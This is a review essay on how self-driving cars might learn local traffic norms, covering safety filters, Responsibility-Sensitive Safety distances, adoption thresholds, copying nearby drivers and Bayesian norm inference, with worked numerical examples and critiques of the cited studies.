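Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, give a mathematical guarantee for a version of this default. Their agent learns by trial and error, first on many simulated tasks and then on a new real one, and has to respect a safety constraint throughout the real one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy π is safe in a task if

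V_c(π) ≥ 0

where V_c is the total constraint score the agent can expect, with later moments counting for less. In simulation, the algorithm learns a good policy for each of a representative set of tasks. It also learns one cautious policy, π_s, that is safe in all of them. In the new task, it starts with π_s and gradually mixes in the most promising of the other policies, π_l:

π = (1 − α) π_s + α π_l

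The weight α starts at zero. At the beginning of each run, the agent picks π_l with probability α and the other policy otherwise, then follows its choice to the end. It then compares its average results with what it would expect if π_l suited this task. If they differ too much, it discards π_l and tries another candidate. If they match for long enough, it raises α.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent uses while learning is safe and the agent ends up close to the best safe policy. They tested the algorithm only in a 7-by-7 grid world, where the tasks differed in how often the agent's moves went astray. All the methods they compared stayed safe in ten test tasks, and theirs lost about half as much reward during learning as the best of the others.

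The proof depends on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy on a road. One is that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks, which MandRIL and PEMIRL also assume. Ni and Kamgarpour leave tasks from other distributions to future work.

The other assumption is that some single policy is safe by some margin in every task. For driving, they say, this holds if one policy avoids all collisions in every task. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that no such policy exists, because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from hitting it. Developers could instead require a low expected number of collisions, which is easier to satisfy but gives a weaker guarantee.

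Even when both assumptions hold, "safe" refers to an average over runs. The grid world experiment limited the expected cost of entering dangerous squares to 1.5. Suppose, with invented figures, that π_s has an expected cost of 0.5 and π_l has 4.5. A mixture that follows π_l in a quarter of runs averages 1.5 and counts as safe, even though π_l's expected cost is three times the limit. An average limit may be acceptable for a robot that occasionally brushes against a wall, but it is poorly suited to left turns across traffic.

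The agent also learns from its own runs, not from bystanders, and it may need many of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a safety margin half the maximum, 10,000 planned runs and δ, which sets the allowed chance of failure, at 0.01, the formula keeps α at zero for roughly the first 1,900 runs. A car passing through town would therefore follow the cautious policy for its whole visit.

### A fixed safety filter

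Developers can also separate safety from learning. A fixed filter removes dangerous actions, and the learned part of the software chooses among the rest. Even if the car badly misreads the local norms, it can't choose an action that the filter has removed.

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL, a planner of this kind built at the self-driving company Motional. DriveIRL usually generates 50 to 150 possible trajectories for the next few seconds. For each one, the filter simulates the car following it for one second and then braking firmly, at 2.5 m/s², while every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s². It rejects the trajectory if the car would come within 1.5 meters of the vehicle ahead. A neural network trained by IRL on human driving in Las Vegas then picks the best of those left.

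On 3,000 recorded scenarios, adding the filter reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1% (from about nine scenarios to three) and tailgating from 1.7% to 0.6%. The progress score fell slightly, from 0.986 to 0.971. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the car.

Phan-Minh and colleagues also tested the filter on the Las Vegas Strip. The human operator took over twice because of undesired behavior in 11 miles without the filter, and never for that reason in 8.5 miles with it. These distances are too short to show much.

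The filter mattered even more during training. The network learned to prefer whichever generated trajectory was closest to the human driver's. When Phan-Minh and colleagues let it learn from trajectories that might be unsafe, the collision rate in a smaller test rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. A car that learns from other drivers will sometimes see dangerous driving, and filtering its actions may not be enough if it has already learned from those examples.

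A filter can fail when its assumptions about other drivers are wrong. DriveIRL's filter treats every other vehicle as braking, which is cautious when following a car but not when facing one that is about to turn. It would treat a left-turner waiting at the light as staying put. The filter as described would therefore let the car set off on green, and would start rejecting trajectories only once the turning vehicle was ahead of it. A car that relied on the filter would be unprepared for the Pittsburgh left, though this isn't a fault in what Phan-Minh and colleagues built, since they were mainly interested in following traffic.

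### Safe distances, and whether they should vary by place

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a more general set of rules called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarizes it, a car at a safe distance from another may accelerate or brake freely within its own limits. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car must perform a prescribed maneuver, the "proper response", within a set reaction time. These maneuvers can be uncomfortable and increase fuel use, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022).

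The safe distance behind another vehicle, written out in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020), is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates at rate a throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at b_r. The last term is the distance the front car covers while braking at b_f, the hardest braking that should reasonably be expected of it.

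The safe distance depends heavily on b_f. In an invented example, both vehicles are traveling at 15 m/s, the response time is half a second, a is 2 m/s² and b_r is 5 m/s². If the front vehicle brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the safe distance is 14.6 meters. At 8 m/s² it is 19.3 meters, and for a race car that can brake at 20 m/s² it is 27.7 meters.

Weast argues that these parameters should vary by place, because what counts as a safe distance may be entirely different in Germany and Italy. In his view, they set a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", and developers can tune them to local expectations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to discussions with regulators.

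There is a strong case for varying the parameters that describe physical conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) compares an icy hill with flat, dry pavement and concludes that people are unlikely to want to use a vehicle that keeps the same worst-case distance on both. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many small regions and proving the car safe in each.

If drivers in a town often brake hard or cut in, the filter should allow for that. But if they follow each other too closely, a filter tuned to local expectations would make the car copy a risky convention, which the filter is meant to prevent. A sensible compromise is to let the car increase its safety margins by itself when local driving looks more dangerous than expected, but to require engineers and regulators to approve any reduction. The car will sometimes leave larger gaps than nearby drivers do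 and irritate them, as Weast warns, but the extra distance helps if the driver ahead brakes hard, even in a town where few people do.

RSS does better than DriveIRL's filter on the left turn. One of its rules is that right of way is "given, not taken", so a car with a green light has to yield once the other vehicle clearly will not stop. In a Pittsburgh left, that may leave very little time to react. A car that already suspects the convention can hold back before the turn begins.

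### Slowing down or asking someone

Slowing down gives the car more time to observe and makes any collision less severe. Because it works under almost any convention, it is a good response when no other default applies. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive driving confuses human drivers and blocks traffic. A hospital robot can stop in a corridor for ten seconds without much trouble, but a car that stops that long at a green light may cause a collision.

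The hospital robot could also use those ten seconds to ask a question. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places on the Penn State campus, including two libraries and two kitchens. At each place, the robot asked up to three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it was allowed to talk loudly or walk around. The questions took about ten seconds in total. Ayub and Wagner limited the number of questions to avoid annoying people, but chose three arbitrarily.

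Pepper recorded each answer as an uncertainty interval, [1, 1] for yes and [0, 0] for no. The experimenter said that talking quietly was not allowed in the first library but was allowed in the second, so the interval widened to [0, 0.5]. The wider interval records the disagreement but doesn't show whether libraries have different rules or one of the answers was wrong.

The method also seems to give the first answer too much weight. Pepper visited only two places of each kind, so when the answers disagreed, it had heard one yes and one no. Yet some of these pairs produced the interval [0, 0.5] and others [0.5, 1], apparently depending on which answer came first. A robot that compared these intervals with an adoption threshold could act differently in two places where it had heard the same answers.

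An experimenter typed in the answers, and Ayub and Wagner assumed they were all correct. In a real hospital, a visitor may not know the rules, and a nurse may give the official rule rather than the one that staff follow. Pepper also chose its questions at random and never asked about some actions. It did not yet use the answers to decide what to do, which Ayub and Wagner left for later work.

Asking is most useful for a car before the trip. It could ask its owner or a local fleet manager whether drivers in town let left-turning cars go first. The car can weigh the answer along with its own observations, and the answer may count for more than several observed encounters if the person has driven there for years.

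### The adoption threshold

Whether the car should wait at the green light depends on how likely the convention is and how much each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the town has the convention. Compared with ignoring it, acting on the convention brings a benefit B if it exists and a cost C if it does not. Acting is better on average when

p B > (1 − p) C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

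The right-hand side is the adoption threshold. If B and C are equal, the car should act when the convention is more likely than not to exist. If B is 99 times C, a probability of just over 1% is enough.

A car going straight acts on the convention by waiting for the left-turner. All the figures here are invented. Waiting takes 3 seconds, which costs $0.017 if time is worth $20 an hour. Suppose that in a town with the convention, setting off immediately leads to a crash once in 4,000 encounters, and the average crash costs $20,000. The expected cost of not waiting there is $5 per encounter.

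C is then $0.017. B is $5 minus $0.017, because waiting takes time in either kind of town. The threshold is 0.017/5, or 0.0034. A prior of 0.05 is about 15 times as high, so the car should wait at the first light, before it has observed anyone. It then uses its observations of local drivers mainly to decide when it can stop waiting.

The result changes if waiting can cause a collision. Suppose that where the convention is absent, the driver behind sees the green light, moves off and hits the waiting car once in every 50,000 waits. If each collision costs $10,000, this adds an average of $0.20 to the cost of each wait. The example assumes that this risk doesn't exist in towns with the convention, because drivers there expect the pause.

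| Rear-end risk where the convention is absent | C | Threshold | Wait at a prior of 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.017 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 1 in 50,000 | $0.217 | 0.042 | Yes, barely |
| 1 in 25,000 | $0.417 | 0.077 | No |

If there were no rear-end risk, the car would be right to wait even if the developers' prior were far too high. With that risk included, a small error in the prior or in either crash rate could reverse the decision, so local evidence matters a great deal. With the likelihood ratio of 6 used earlier, seeing one driver let a left-turner through would raise the probability from 5% to 24%, well above all three thresholds.

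Delays to other people count too. If five cars are waiting behind and each loses 3 seconds, C rises to $0.10 and the threshold to 0.02, even without any rear-end risk.

The car could also move off a second late and slowly enough to stop if the oncoming car turns. Suppose this cuts the expected crash cost in a town with the convention from $5 to $0.50, and the rear-end cost elsewhere from $0.20 to $0.02. At a prior of 0.05, moving off slowly costs about $0.05 per encounter, compared with $0.21 for waiting and $0.25 for going normally. Looking for such a compromise by default may save more than estimating p precisely.

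The same formula covers turning first, where C includes the cost of a crash.

### What caution costs

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared cautious and less cautious behavior in a simple computer game. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, on paths that crossed. The players could change speed but not direction. Both started with 50 points, lost points for time spent speeding up or slowing down, and could win 50 by crossing first. A collision left the vehicle's player with −100 points and the pedestrian's with −150. The 96 participants played 3,456 rounds of about six seconds against each other.

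Yang and colleagues then tested five language models at 6,924 moments when a human player had made a clear decision. Each model took over from that player for two seconds while the opponent repeated its recorded movements. A neural network trained on the human games estimated how likely a collision was and how likely the model's side was to cross first.

Given only a neutral description of the game, four of the five models had a higher collision probability than the human players. The exception, GPT-5.4-Mini, was safer but crossed first less often. A risk-averse prompt, which told the models that their fear of a collision outweighed their desire to cross, reduced collisions but made the models so hesitant that their chance of crossing first fell significantly below the human level.

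A third prompt stated three principles that Yang and colleagues had drawn from the human games:

- Make the outcome predictable, so that both players can tell early who will go first.
- Take complementary roles, with one player claiming priority and the other yielding.
- Recognize who has the advantage, for example by being closer or faster, and let that player go first.

This prompt worked better. Three models were less likely to collide than humans and crossed first about as often. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite crossed first more often than humans without colliding more often, and GPT-5.4-Mini was still hesitant, but less so than under the other prompts.

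The language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained small networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each prompt. Another 24 people each played 72 rounds against these networks. When the network copied the model prompted with the three principles, the two players' combined score was nearly four times as high as with the neutral prompt and 43% higher than in games between humans.

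However, it was only 12% higher than with the risk-averse prompt. These figures imply that the risk-averse network and its human partners scored about 28% more than pairs of humans. Caution lowered the score, but in this game it was still a better default than playing like an ordinary person. The heavy penalties for collisions probably explain much of this, and caution would do less well in a game that penalized delay more.

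The comparison between prompts isn't entirely fair either, because only the models given the three principles also received running measurements of how predictable the outcome was and how selfishly each player was behaving. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information. The same network produced the predictability measurement and estimated the collision probabilities, which could have inflated the results with recorded opponents, though not the live scores. The instructions also appear to make the penalty for changing the vehicle's speed four times too large. All the prompts shared that mistake, so it matters more for the comparison with humans.

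When copies of the same network played each other, those without the third principle scored worse because two identical players had no way to decide which should go first. Two cars from the same company could get stuck in the same way if both are programmed to wait by default when in doubt.

The third principle would need changing before anyone used it on a road. Vehicles lost fewer points in a collision, so the prompt encouraged them to be more assertive and pedestrians to be more careful. This may describe how people played, but a real car should not push ahead on the grounds that a pedestrian would be hurt more in a collision.

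Yang and colleagues also extracted their principles offline, from thousands of games in a single simplified setting. A car could include such principles in its default behavior, but it would not have learned them from local people, and the study doesn't show whether they hold in towns with different conventions.

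## Copying what everyone nearby does, without a model of norms

A car that doesn't know the local norms usually has drivers around it who do, and the simplest way to benefit from their knowledge is to copy them. Landolfi and Dragan (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*. When the drivers near the car all behave the same way, the algorithm gives the car an incentive to match them, even if its software contains no reason for the behavior.

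They also considered giving the car a list of ways the world might differ from its model, such as hidden obstacles, and using other drivers' movements as evidence of which differences were real. But no one can list every possible difference. If the developers left out the rule about pulling over for ambulances, the car has no hypothesis that explains why everyone is moving to the right. Copying the other drivers avoids this problem because the car doesn't need to explain their behavior.

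### The penalty for being different

Without copying, the car plans a short distance ahead by maximizing an ordinary reward:

R = Σ_t θᵀ φ(x_t, u_t)

Here x_t is the state at time t and u_t is the steering and acceleration. The features φ coverSuch things as avoiding other cars, keeping to a lane and staying on the road. Landolfi and Dragan fitted the feature weights θ by IRL to examples of driving in a simulator. The car carries out the first action in its plan and then plans again.

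The copying car maximizes the same reward minus a penalty:

R_c = R − β Σ_i Σ_j d(μ_ij, ψ_i(x_0, x_1)) / σ²_ij

Each *social feature* ψ_i measures one aspect of how a car moves from one moment to the next, such as the distance it covers or its change of heading. Within a group of cars j, the feature has mean μ_ij and variance σ²_ij. The function d measures how far the car's own next movement would be from the group's mean, and β sets the weight of the whole penalty.

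Dividing by the variance makes the penalty for differing from other drivers large when they agree on something and tiny when they are all doing different things. The car can therefore match the speed of the traffic while choosing its own lane.

Landolfi and Dragan used three groups: the movements that any car made at the robot car's current position, at any time; the cars now in its lane; and all the cars now nearby on the road. The smaller groups matter because an average over the whole road could hide a swerve that everyone makes at one spot.

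### An example with speeds

Suppose the car's own reward is highest at 65 mph and falls with the squared difference from that speed. If the penalty also uses squared differences and both have a weight of 1, the car chooses the speed v that minimizes

(v − 65)² + (v − μ)² / σ²

The solution is

v = 65 + (μ − 65) / (1 + σ²)

Suppose three nearby cars are traveling at 74, 75 and 76 mph. Their mean speed is 75 and the variance is 1, so the car speeds up to 70 mph. If the others are traveling at 70, 75 and 80 mph, the mean is the same but the variance is 25, and the car chooses about 65.4 mph.

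Changing β changes the fraction of the gap that the car closes, which is β / (β + σ²):

| β | Others at 74, 75 and 76 mph | Others at 70, 75 and 80 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.9 mph | 65.0 mph |
| 1 | 70.0 mph | 65.4 mph |
| 10 | 74.1 mph | 67.9 mph |

So β largely determines whether the car follows the surrounding traffic or ignores it. Landolfi and Dragan set it to 1 because that value visibly changed the car's path, and they left a principled way to choose it to future work.

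The formula for v looks like the Kalman filter's correction step. It would be the right way to combine two noisy measurements of a single correct speed if the others' average had error variance σ². But the spread among drivers doesn't measure that error, since three drivers can agree closely on a speed that is wrong for this car.

The formula doesn't include the number of drivers either, so twenty cars with a variance of 1 have no more influence than three with the same variance. Two cars at 74.5 and 75.5 mph have a variance of 0.5 and would change the car's speed to 71.7 mph, a larger change than the twenty would cause. With only one car nearby, the sample variance is undefined.

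The penalty can also count the same agreement several times. On a straight road, the total distance a car covers and the distance it covers along the road both measure its speed. If the three cars at 74 to 76 mph are in the robot car's lane and no others are nearby, two of the groups consist of the same three cars. Their agreement on speed is then counted four times, and the robot car in the example would travel at 73 mph instead of 70.

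### Four scenarios and a crash

Landolfi and Dragan tested the algorithm in a simple driving simulator, where the car could observe the other cars perfectly. They used the same β in every scenario and wrote no special rules for any of them.

| Scenario | Car without copying | Copying car |
|---|---|---|
| Other drivers swerve around a stalled car that the robot car cannot see | Crashes | Swerves |
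| Other drivers move to the right lane for an ambulance | Does not yield | Moves right |
| Other drivers go slightly over the speed limit | Keeps to the limit | Speeds up, but stays slower than the others |
| Three cars ahead take a highway exit | Stays on its route | Takes the exit by mistake |

The stalled car is the best example in favor of copying. The robot car does not detect the stalled car, so better planning alone could not avoid it, and the other drivers' behavior is the only source of information about it. The result with speeding traffic is harder to call a success, because whether a car should speed when everyone else does is a separate question.

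In the exit scenario, the three drivers ahead act alike only because they are going to the same place. Landolfi and Dragan say that such coincidences are fairly common and that a more sophisticated choice of β might help. Lowering β everywhere would not help, because it would weaken the pull toward a useful swerve by the same factor. Lowering it only near exits could work, but developers would then have to list the coincidental reasons drivers might act alike, and copying was attractive because it needed no such list.

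Two further tests showed that the car could be selective about what it copied. When everyone else drove erratically, it followed almost the same path as a car that did not copy others. When the others kept to one speed but changed lanes in different ways, it sped up without copying their lane changes.

In the last test, Landolfi and Dragan returned to the stalled car and added random variation to the other drivers' paths. The robot car still swerved at the two lower levels of variation. At the highest level, the other paths varied so much that the penalty lost its effect, and the robot car crashed.

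That crash shows a basic weakness of the method. When nearby drivers disagree, the autonomous car goes back to its own plan, which there led straight into the obstacle. Real drivers could easily disagree in this way. If half passed the stalled car on the left and half on the right, their average sideways movement would be zero and the variance would be large. The autonomous car would then get only a weak penalty, which would favor driving straight ahead. A human driver would probably notice that nobody was driving through that spot.

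### What people thought of the copying car

In the first of two user studies, participants watched videos of both cars in all four scenarios. They answered eleven questions, including whether they would feel safe in each car and whether they would be embarrassed to ride in it. Overall, they rated the copying car significantly better on every scale. In individual scenarios, they favored it in the first three but not at the exit.

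Many participants mentioned the crash, so Landolfi and Dragan ran a second study without the stalled car. The difference in safety ratings shrank, but the difference in social ratings stayed about the same. When asked, 83% of participants said they would rather ride in the copying car, and 91% said they would rather share the road with it.

These percentages apparently come from only twelve people. Landolfi and Dragan do not give the number of participants, but they report their main comparisons as F(1,11), and when the same people rate two cars, the second number is one less than the number of people. The 83% would then be ten people and the 91% eleven. Even if the twelve were a random sample of the public, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 52% to 98% for riding in the car and from 62% to nearly 100% for sharing the road with it. The second study is therefore some evidence that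 people don't reject the copying car, but it is too small to show how large a majority would choose it.

The videos may also have made the mistake seem less important than it would be in daily use. Participants saw one wrong exit and one ambulance, but a car on a highway passes exits far more often than it meets ambulances. Someone whose car took the wrong exit every week might answer differently.

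### Agreement without a norm

The variance measures only whether nearby drivers are moving alike, which can happen without any convention. They may be leaving the same football game or be stuck behind the same truck. Drivers in a line also respond to the one in front, so three cars may brake together because of one person's decision. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the other cars are copying too.

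Adding features makes coincidences more likely. Landolfi and Dragan acknowledge that "with enough features, there will always be something to follow." Suppose the car tracks five features in each of three groups, and each of the 15 combinations has a 5% chance of showing strong agreement by accident. If these chances are independent, the car will find something to copy 54% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real features overlap, so the 54% is only an illustration. But if the car tracks too few features, it misses behavior that matters.

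The method is poorly suited to the Pittsburgh left because drivers going straight wait only when an oncoming driver is signaling left, but the three groups mix encounters with and without a driver turning left. The convention also applies only to the driver at the front of the line, so the car will rarely have several drivers to copy at once.

Copying could be dangerous when the car is turning left. If two drivers ahead hurried across, copying the lane group could make the car follow them just as oncoming traffic started to move. The ordinary reward includes a feature for avoiding collisions, but this is one term in a sum, and Landolfi and Dragan note that the copying penalty outweighs the ordinary reward when others agree strongly. A fixed safety filter would be a sensible addition, since it could block the turn and still allow the swerve around the stalled car if the next lane was clear.

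The copying car also learns nothing about the town. It has no probability to compare with an adoption threshold, and it can only imitate other drivers, whereas the left-turn convention mainly requires accommodating them. Other cars stop influencing it once they leave, which has the advantage of keeping it from carrying a mistaken habit to the next intersection.

Copying is probably most useful in situations that developers didn't anticipate, where a car would otherwise carry on as normal. Even then, if several drivers ahead do the same thing and the car can't explain why, it could treat this as a warning and slow down before deciding whether to follow. At the exit, this would delay the car by a few seconds instead of sending it on a detour, but slowing down wouldn't be enough when it needs to move out of an ambulance's way.

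### Later work

Later researchers still treated other drivers' behavior as informative, but most of those discussed here dropped the copying penalty. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception*, point out that Landolfi and Dragan assume other drivers are often right. Their own car tries to infer why a driver acts as they do. In their simulation, a human-driven car blocks the robot car's view of a pedestrian. When the human driver slows down, the robot car quickly raises its estimate of the probability that someone is crossing and prepares to stop. A planner that ignored hidden pedestrians braked too late.

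Inferring a hidden pedestrian from another driver's braking works with a single driver, while the copying formula needs at least two. The car can also respond to the pedestrian directly instead of matching how hard someone else brakes. But it can make this inference only if hidden pedestrians are among the hypotheses it considers, and Sun and colleagues tested only this scenario. As a compromise on speed, their car follows its estimate of the current traffic speed but never exceeds the legal limit.

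Real traffic data support part of the reasoning behind the stalled-car scenario. *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (Itkina, Mun and colleagues, 2021) uses one second of a driver's movements to infer what might lie ahead of that driver, outside the robot car's view. Its method outperformed earlier ones on recordings from a busy intersection without traffic lights. The method produces several possible maps with probabilities, because the same behavior can have different causes. For example, a driver moving at a constant speed may be in traffic or on an empty road. The copying formula cannot represent that ambiguity, so the result supports learning from other drivers but not copying them.

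In two other projects, the car learned to copy other drivers during training instead. Chen and Krähenbühl (2022), in *Learning from All Vehicles*, trained a driving policy on the behavior of every vehicle the robot car observed, and improved the driving score on a public simulation benchmark by 25 points over earlier methods. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) reports gains from a similar approach on nuPlan, a large collection of recorded driving. It notes that some of the observed drivers may be unsafe and suggests filtering them out. Training on many drivers should make coincidences less of a problem, because people who happen to take the same exit in one recording go different ways in others. However, the car no longer adapts immediately to whatever the drivers around it are doing.

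None of these projects tests Landolfi and Dragan's formula on real traffic, and there appears to be no published test elsewhere. *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles* (Dong, van Arem and Farah, 2025), a review of 68 studies, lists Landolfi and Dragan's paper among those that relied on simulation. Researchers could run a first test without putting a robot car on the road. They could take highway recordings, calculate the penalty for one car at a time, and count how often strong agreement came from an obstacle or a closed lane and how often from a shared exit. Those counts would also give developers some basis for choosing β.

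## Inferring norms by Bayesian updating

A car could keep a list of norms the town might have, with a probability for each, and revise the probabilities as it watches people. Unlike a car that only copies nearby drivers, it would still have norms to follow after those drivers leave.

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the candidate norms, including conventions such as letting the first left-turner go.
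2. Give each candidate a prior, based on how common it is in other towns.
3. Work out how probable each action would be if the candidate held and if it did not.
4. Watch what bystanders do and update each probability with Bayes' rule.
5. Act on candidates whose probability is above the adoption threshold, and otherwise keep to the safe default.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which includes an overview of ways for software to identify norms, credits Cranefield and colleagues with introducing this kind of Bayesian hypothesis testing.

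### The left turn, worked through

The left-turn numbers in this section are invented. Suppose the first oncoming driver yields to the left-turner with probability 0.7 in towns with the convention and 0.1 elsewhere, and the prior probability that a town has the convention is 0.05. Seeing a driver yield multiplies the odds that the town has the convention by 0.7/0.1, or 7. Seeing a driver refuse multiplies them by 0.3/0.9, or 1/3.

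| Observed so far | Odds | Probability of the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 19 | 0.05 |
| One yield | 7 to 19 | 0.27 |
| Two yields | 49 to 19 | 0.72 |
| Three yields | 343 to 19 | 0.948 |
| Four yields | 2,401 to 19 | 0.992 |
| Four yields, then a refusal | 2,401 to 57 | 0.977 |
| Three refusals and no yields | 1 to 513 | 0.002 |

The refusal after four yields makes little difference, because three drivers in ten refuse even where the convention exists. Three refusals at the start push the probability below 0.003, but four yields in a row would bring it back up to 0.82.

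The answer depends much more on how often drivers yield in ordinary towns (assumed to be 10% of the time) than on how often they yield in towns with the convention (70%). If drivers in ordinary towns yield 30% of the time, four yields give a probability of only 0.61. If instead drivers in towns with the convention yield 50% of the time, four yields still give 0.97. Developers should therefore measure the rate in ordinary towns especially carefully. Fortunately, most of their data will probably come from such towns.

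### Telling a norm from a preference

A norm differs from a personal preference in that many unrelated people follow it, even when it puts them at a disadvantage, and others object when someone breaks it. A driver who yields, for example, may just like being polite.

The maximum-entropy model shows why the driver's loss from yielding matters. In that model, a 10% chance of yielding without the convention means that the driver loses about 2.2 points on balance by yielding. To raise that chance to 70%, the convention must be worth about 3 points to the driver. The next table keeps that value fixed and changes only the loss from yielding.

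| Cost of yielding | Chance of yielding without the convention | Chance with it | A yield multiplies the odds by | A refusal divides them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 11 |
| 2.2 points | 10% | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| 4 points | 2% | 28% | 15 | 1.4 |

If traffic beyond the intersection is at a standstill, the oncoming driver loses nothing by yielding, so the car learns little from a yield and a lot from a refusal. The reverse is true when the driver is in a hurry and has a truck close behind. A car that used the same likelihood ratio in both situations would ignore this difference.

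A breach can be evidence for a norm if people enforce the norm. Suppose some towns have a convention of yielding to left-turning drivers, who honk after 20% of refusals to yield in those towns and after 2% elsewhere. A single refusal lowers the car's estimate of the probability that a town has the convention from 5% to 1.7%. If a honk follows, the odds rise tenfold and the estimate rises to 15%, three times the original. To make this second update, the car must work out who honked at whom and why.

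### How people infer norms

Tan and Ong found the same fall and rise in people's judgments. They showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a customer could return a tray after eating or leave it behind. In the other, a pedestrian could keep some crumpled paper or throw it on the ground. An onlooker could object or say nothing. Participants thought a norm less likely to exist after a breach, and more likely again if the onlooker objected.

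Tan and Ong then compared five models of how people reach these judgments. They tested each model's predictions against the judgments of about 50 people per story, and took the probabilities for each model from other participants' answers. The table gives the correlation between predictions and judgments.

| Model | Returning a tray | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect actions both directly and by changing desires | 0.944 | 0.934 |
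| Norms and desires affect actions, but norms don't change desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Participants' direct answers and their littering judgments both supported the model in the top row. When asked directly, participants expected a norm to change what people want, and also what people do when their desires stay the same. But for the tray, both simpler models that combined norms with desires predicted better, and the top model did no better than one that ignored norms. Tan and Ong suggest that participants' answers varied too much to tell the models apart.

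They conclude that the top model is the best of the five, partly because it has the highest average correlation across the two stories (0.939, compared with 0.931 and 0.905). The margin is small, and each correlation is based on a handful of average judgments. The norms-only model fails much more clearly, so a car should allow for what individual drivers want as well as what the town expects.

The study provides less evidence about unfamiliar norms. Many participants were already certain that the norms existed before they saw anyone act, and they judged most of the actions by imagining them.

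### A newcomer with 68 candidate norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, tested the whole procedure in a simulated world of apple orchards, private territories and a river that gradually filled with dirt, which slowed the apples' growth. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms. One norm forbade taking apples from someone else's territory, and another required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty.

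A newcomer watched them for 300 steps. It had a list of 68 candidates, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations, each with a prior of 0.05, and it adopted any candidate whose probability reached 0.95. To predict what the others would do under a candidate norm ν, it planned on their behalf and assumed that they chose action a in state s with probability proportional to

exp(Q_ν(s, a))

Here Q_ν is the total reward an agent could expect after taking the action if ν were the only norm. An agent lost 1 point, the value of an apple, for breaking a prohibition.

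The newcomer learned most of the real norms within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that learners without such a model have needed. But the newcomer also adopted many norms that did not exist. The table shows results with five norms active. *Recall* is the share of real norms the newcomer adopted, and *precision* is the share of its adopted norms that were real.

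| Steps | Recall | Precision | Real norms adopted | False norms adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 4.2 | 8.8 |

The last two columns are estimates calculated from the averages Oldenburg and Tan report. They suggest that in the second half of the run, further observation mostly added false norms. The same calculation gives roughly 9 to 12 false norms after 300 steps whether the agents followed one norm or five, so many of the false norms probably had little to do with the real ones.

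Fewer than a third of the norms the newcomer adopted were real, whereas at least 95% would have been if its probabilities had been accurate. The updating made it far too confident. The priors were not the cause, because 68 candidates at 0.05 each give an expected 3.4 real norms, fewer than the five that were active. A car with the same fault would often adopt norms on evidence that didn't justify them, however carefully its developers had chosen the adoption threshold.

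Oldenburg and Tan identify several causes, one of which is that the newcomer updated its belief in each candidate norm separately, as if no other norm existed, although many candidates overlapped. For example, the list had seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30% to 60% dirt. Once one version explains the behavior, the others should lose support, but separate updating prevents this.

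The same would happen to a car with two candidate norms, "let the first left-turner go" and "let any turning vehicle go", each with a prior of 0.05. Suppose both predict that drivers will yield to the left-turner 70% of the time. After four yields, a car that updates each norm separately gives both a probability of 0.992. If it instead treats them as competing explanations, each gets just under 0.5, which reflects that the car still has to find out which is right.

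The newcomer also inferred that some states were forbidden when the others had just happened to avoid them. It inferred that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river rarely got that dirty because agents kept cleaning it. A car that never saw anyone stop outside a closed shop might likewise conclude that stopping there was forbidden. It should count an observation as evidence for a prohibition only if the driver it was watching could have broken the rule and had some reason to.

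Obligations that were hard to fulfill caused the opposite mistake. One norm required farmers to pay cleaners in apples, which meant running after the cleaners. Farmers often failed, and after 300 steps the newcomer gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4. A driver at the light may want to yield but be unable to stop safely because someone is following too closely. If the car can detect the vehicle behind that driver, it should treat the failure to yield as weak evidence against a yielding norm.

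Some of the false norms would do no harm. For example, an agent that cleans the river at 30% dirt will also satisfy a rule about cleaning it at 40%. False norms matter more when they cause a car to proceed. Learning norms was also easier in the simulation than it would be on a street, because the newcomer could see every action and the experienced agents were certain of the norms.

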